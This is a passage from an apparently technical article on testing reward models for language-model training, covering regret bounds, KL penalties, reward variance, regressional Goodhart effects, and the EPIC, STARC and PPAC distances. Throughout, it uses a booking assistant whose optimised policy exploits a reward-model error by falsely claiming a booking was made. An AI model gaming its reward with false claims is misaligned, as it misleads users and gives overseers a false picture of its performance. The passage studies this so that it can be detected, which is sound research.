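The regret is therefore at most 2Kε. In the example, suppose the false claim has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward slightly above 1, a correct reply earns 1 on both scales, and the reward model makes no other errors. The average error is then about 0.0001. A policy that always makes the false claim has K = 10,000, so the bound is about 2, which guarantees nothing when true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The actual regret is 1, the worst possible. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) state the general conclusion in the title of their paper, *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions: Low training error does not guarantee low regret*.

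A low enough error does guarantee low regret, but the threshold depends on K. With K = 10,000, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000005. Testing on the outputs that the optimised policy will produce would keep K small, but the tester doesn't have that policy yet. *STARC* makes this objection to test sets in general, since optimising a reward necessarily changes the distribution of outputs.

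Developers can limit the change by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the new policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the false claim scores one point more than the other replies, which all score the same. The policy that maximises the penalised reward then multiplies the starting odds of a false claim by e^(1/λ). False claims make up 1.5% of its replies if λ is 0.2, but 69% if λ is 0.1. A stronger penalty reduces the risk but also limits any increase in good replies that the starting policy rarely gives.

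### Scores that are too close together

Multiplying every score by 0.001 leaves pairwise accuracy, AUC and the exact Jensen-Shannon divergence unchanged, but it makes the reward signal in reinforcement learning a thousand times weaker.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses. If the booking assistant asks for the date half the time (score 0.9) and offers a hotel half the time (score 0.2), the reward variance is ½ × ½ × 0.7² = 0.1225.

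The main idea of the proof is visible in a policy with one adjustable parameter per response. If response i has probability pᵢ and score rᵢ, and r̄ is the average score, training pushes the parameter for response i with strength pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Because pᵢ is at most 1,

Σ pᵢ²(rᵢ − r̄)² ≤ Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)² = reward variance

The length of the gradient is therefore at most the standard deviation of the scores. Razin and colleagues show that low variance also keeps a small gradient from growing quickly once training starts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

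The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, and its constant depends on the network and the maximum response length. It gives only a lower bound on training time. Under the same assumptions and without a penalty, multiplying the scores by 0.001 makes training exactly 1,000 times slower but raises the bound only by a factor of 100.

A second theorem compares two reward models for a policy with a separate parameter for each response. One ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, so training can be arbitrarily slow. The other scores one good response far above the rest and ranks all the remaining pairs wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, its pairwise accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet it trains the policy quickly if the policy already produces the good response reasonably often. The theorem proves that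 such reward models exist but doesn't establish that they are common.

Best-of-n avoids this problem because a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly will pick a truly best one from any set, however small the gaps between its scores.

#### How reward variance affected training

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the released reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and varied the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale.

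| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
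| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The model with compressed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could fall.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. The published rank correlations are consistent with a sample of six reward models. With that sample size, the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation would be 0.07 to 0.98.

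Comparing the five trained models also can't separate the effects of variance and accuracy on the policy's responses, because the two measures correlate at 0.999 among them. Only the sixth model has high accuracy and low variance, and the researchers built it that way. The experiment confirms that low variance can make an accurate reward model a poor choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens with reward models that developers use.

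#### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The scores from one reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Suppose a reward model gives a high score only to "What day are you travelling?" and the same low score to everything else, including the equally good "Which date suits you?" A policy that often uses the first wording gets a clear signal. A policy that almost always uses the second gets nearly constant scores and learns very slowly. A reward model that favours the second wording has the opposite effect. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove a theorem.

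They also trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four released reward models, and the best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, with the lowest RewardBench score of the four (65.4), and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly. Malik and colleagues found that reward models of a different lineage from the policy often worked badly. Differences in variance might help explain this, although they didn't test it.

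A tester can measure reward variance before training, without labels, by drawing several responses per prompt from the starting policy and scoring them. But variance alone doesn't show whether the reward model separates responses by quality or by length.

#### What normalising the rewards can fix

Putting the reward models on a common scale cancels a uniform factor such as 0.001. It can't widen the reward gaps between a policy's likely responses relative to those between other responses, so the reward variances in the table still differ.

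GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, usually also divides scores by their standard deviation within each group of responses to the same prompt. Scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Small gaps alone therefore no longer slow training. But if the differences of 0.001 are noise, the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from differences of 0.4.

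Razin and colleagues similarly warn that multiplying all rewards by a large factor also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In their preliminary experiments, such scaling didn't change the trends. They believe their conclusions also apply to GRPO, but their proofs cover only plain policy gradient.

### Errors that behave like random noise

Even if a reward model's errors are purely random, a response selected for its very high score tends to have a true reward below that score, because the error probably raised the score. Wen and colleagues use this effect, called the regressional Goodhart effect, to derive a relation between accuracy and overoptimisation. They assume that the learned reward is r = r\* + z, where the true reward r\* and the error z are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations σᵣ and σ, respectively.

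For normal variables, the expected true reward of a response with score c is

E[r\* | r = c] = c × σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²)

The fraction on the right, d, is the share of a gain in learned reward that reflects a gain in true reward. If the true reward and the error have equal variance, d is ½, and a response with a learned reward of 4 has an expected true reward of 2.

Pairwise accuracy depends on the same two standard deviations. The reward model misranks two responses if the difference in their errors has the opposite sign to the difference in their true rewards and is larger. Wen and colleagues write the accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but it also has a simple form. Dividing the two differences by their standard deviations gives a point in the plane whose direction is equally likely to be any angle. The misranked cases fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(σ/σᵣ),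 so

accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ/σᵣ) / π

and therefore d = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy)).

In their experiments, Wen and colleagues measured the gain from optimising a learned reward divided by the gain from optimising the true one. Under the assumptions above, this ratio equals √d for best-of-n, whatever n is.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the learned gain that is real (d) | Predicted best-of-n outcome (√d) |
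|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 35% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.95 |

Under these assumptions, a developer using best-of-n would need to know only the accuracy. Any increase in the learned reward would also raise the true reward by the fraction d of that increase. The theory can therefore explain why the true reward rises less than the learned reward, but not why it would fall.

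Wen and colleagues did find declines in the true reward, and their best-of-n results include outliers from the predicted curve. When the reward model trained on unaltered labels served as the true reward, the true reward hardly fell as selection became stronger. When they instead used a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the true reward clearly fell for nearly all the copies, although some pairs in the two settings had similar accuracy. The researchers suggest that errors other than independent noise were responsible.

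The false booking claim is an example of such an error. If the reward model ranks everything else correctly, its accuracy on random pairs of replies is about 99.98%, and the formula predicts almost no loss. Yet best-of-10,000 selects a false claim 63% of the time. The error isn't independent of the true reward, because it affects only bad replies, and it isn't normally distributed, because it is zero for almost all replies and huge for false booking claims. A bias towards long replies would also break the assumptions, since selection would systematically favour length.

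### Distances between reward functions

Perfect pairwise accuracy on every possible output still doesn't guarantee that a reward model ranks policies correctly, because a policy can mix outputs. Suppose the assistant has three replies to the train request:

| Reply | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the date | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for the date in a clumsy way | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Offers a hotel | 0 | 0 |

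The learned reward ranks all three pairs correctly. A policy that always asks clumsily has an average true reward of 0.9, while one that asks well half the time and offers a hotel half the time has 0.5. Their average learned rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so training could move the assistant from the better policy to the worse one. Full optimisation would eventually reach the best reply, but training often stops earlier. *STARC* cites a general result that two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

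Comparing the two reward functions directly would account for the size of the gaps, but subtracting one from the other doesn't work. *STARC* points out that a reward and a large multiple of it rank policies identically even though they are far apart. A tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. A useful distance must ignore differences of scale and potential-based shaping.

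#### EPIC

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) of Gleave and colleagues first converts each reward R into a standard form that removes shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The letter s is a situation, a is an action, and s′ is the next situation. The capital letters stand for situations and actions that the tester draws at random. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving situation s by 1, it lowers the average that the formula subtracts by 1 too, so the changes cancel. The other terms cancel shaping's effect on s′ and any constant.

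Suppose the assistant earns 1 for obtaining the date and 0 otherwise. The potential is 1 when it has the date and 0 when it doesn't, γ is 0.5, there is one action, and the averages weight both situations equally.

| Change of situation | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date missing → missing | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Date missing → known | 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
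| Date known → known | 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Date known → missing | 0 | −1 | 0.125 |

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which removes differences of scale, and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The raw values of the original and shaped rewards in the table have a correlation of 0.93, but their EPIC distance is exactly 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC is called a pseudometric because it can give two different functions a distance of 0, which a true metric cannot do.

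In a one-step task, the standard form is each score minus the average score for its context. For the three replies to the train request, weighted equally, the EPIC distance is 0.42, so it detects the problem that pairwise accuracy misses.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. As before, K is the largest factor by which the test distribution underrepresents anything that the two optimal policies do. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, though the paper extends it to continuous ones. With 10 situations, 5 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 500. For ‖R‖ = 1 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a regret below 1 could require an EPIC distance below 0.0000125. The paper reports that EPIC predicted the success of trained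 policies in its experiments, but the bound is too loose to be of much practical use.

EPIC's random draws also include changes of situation that can't happen, such as going directly from a completed booking to an unknown destination. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for this, because a learned reward can be inaccurate outside its training data. The distance proposed in that paper, DARD, uses knowledge of how situations follow one another to avoid most of these cases. Gleave and colleagues included impossible changes deliberately, since some may become possible in a different environment.

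#### STARC

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) defines a family of distances that are also unaffected by how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose a booking attempt succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for every attempt has the same average as 2 for a success and 0 for a failure, so both rewards rank all policies identically. The EPIC distance between them can still be positive. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution.

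One STARC distance replaces each reward with the amount by which an action beats a fixed reference policy on average, counting later rewards. It then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two. STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret for any pair of policies, not only optimal ones. Any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with them up to constant factors. EPIC gives neither bound under *STARC*'s definition of regret, and in the paper's experiments STARC distances correlated more closely with worst-case regret than EPIC or DARD did.

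Computing STARC distances requires knowing the environment's dynamics and, as with EPIC, having a second reward function for comparison. Outside benchmarks, developers rarely have the true reward function. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest group of similar ones. This could mislead, because reward models trained on the same flawed data may share the same error.

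### Testing whether a reward ranks policies correctly

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need the true reward, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It needs pairs of good and bad trajectories from the same starting situations, and works as follows:

1. Estimate from the good trajectories how much total reward an expert would get after each action.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the bad trajectories.
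3. Improve that policy step by step by raising the probability of actions with high expert estimates. This gives a series of policies that should run from worst to best.
4. Run the policies, rank them by the total reward that the reward model gives them, and compute the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the expected one.

A score of 1 means the reward model ranks the policies as expected, and −1 means it reverses that ranking. PPAC avoids reinforcement learning, but it trains policies by imitation and runs them, so it isn't strictly an offline test.

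Wang and colleagues compared PPAC with an existing pairwise check on five rewards they constructed in descending order of quality. DoorKey is a navigation task in which an agent must find a key and open a door, and HalfCheetah is a simulated running task.

| Reward | Pairwise check, DoorKey | PPAC, DoorKey | Pairwise check, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
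| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC distinguishes rewards that the pairwise check treats as equal. But the check only compared trajectories from a fully trained policy with those from a half-trained one. Pairs in which the worse trajectory pursues the unrelated goal might have revealed the bonuses. In the same experiments, a STARC distance that should by definition be zero for the shaped reward was 1.32 in DoorKey and 0.67 in HalfCheetah, probably because of estimation or implementation errors.

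PPAC relies on each policy improving on the last. Wang and colleagues state that every exact update improves the policy from every situation, but this can't be true in general. Suppose the assistant can either try to book a ticket or hand the user over to a human agent. A successful booking is worth 1, a failed one 0 and a handover 0.9. The assistant tries half the time and succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts, so its average score is 0.451. An expert would succeed every time, so the expert estimates are 1 for trying and 0.9 for handing over.

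An update divides each action's expert estimate by a step-size setting α, multiplies the action's probability by the exponential of the result, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With α = 1, the assistant now tries 52.5% of the time and succeeds in 0.27% of its attempts. Its average falls to 0.429. The expert estimate assumes that an expert will finish the booking, but the assistant has to finish it itself. Wang and colleagues report that the policies improved consistently in their experiments, so the problem may be rare in practice.

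The paper describes two further limits. The expert estimates become unreliable when there are few trajectories, and a high PPAC score is evidence for the reward model only on behaviour that the trajectories cover. PPAC therefore has the same coverage problem as the simpler measures.

### The case for the simple measures

EPIC and STARC assess a reward model by comparing it with the true reward, but a developer who had the true reward could usually train on it directly. Accuracy, AUC and Jensen-Shannon divergence need only samples labelled good or bad.

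The simple measures also detect reward models that fail completely. The pairwise check in the table gave the constant and random rewards the lowest possible score in both tasks. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models with poor benchmark scores produced worse policies.

The mathematical objections are also weaker when a developer uses best-of-n with a small n, because the scale of the scores doesn't matter and the policy doesn't change after the test. For best-of-16, an error that spoils 1% of selections occurs about once in 1,600 outputs, so a random sample of 4,800 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one such error. Best-of-10,000 would need a sample of about three million outputs for the same chance.
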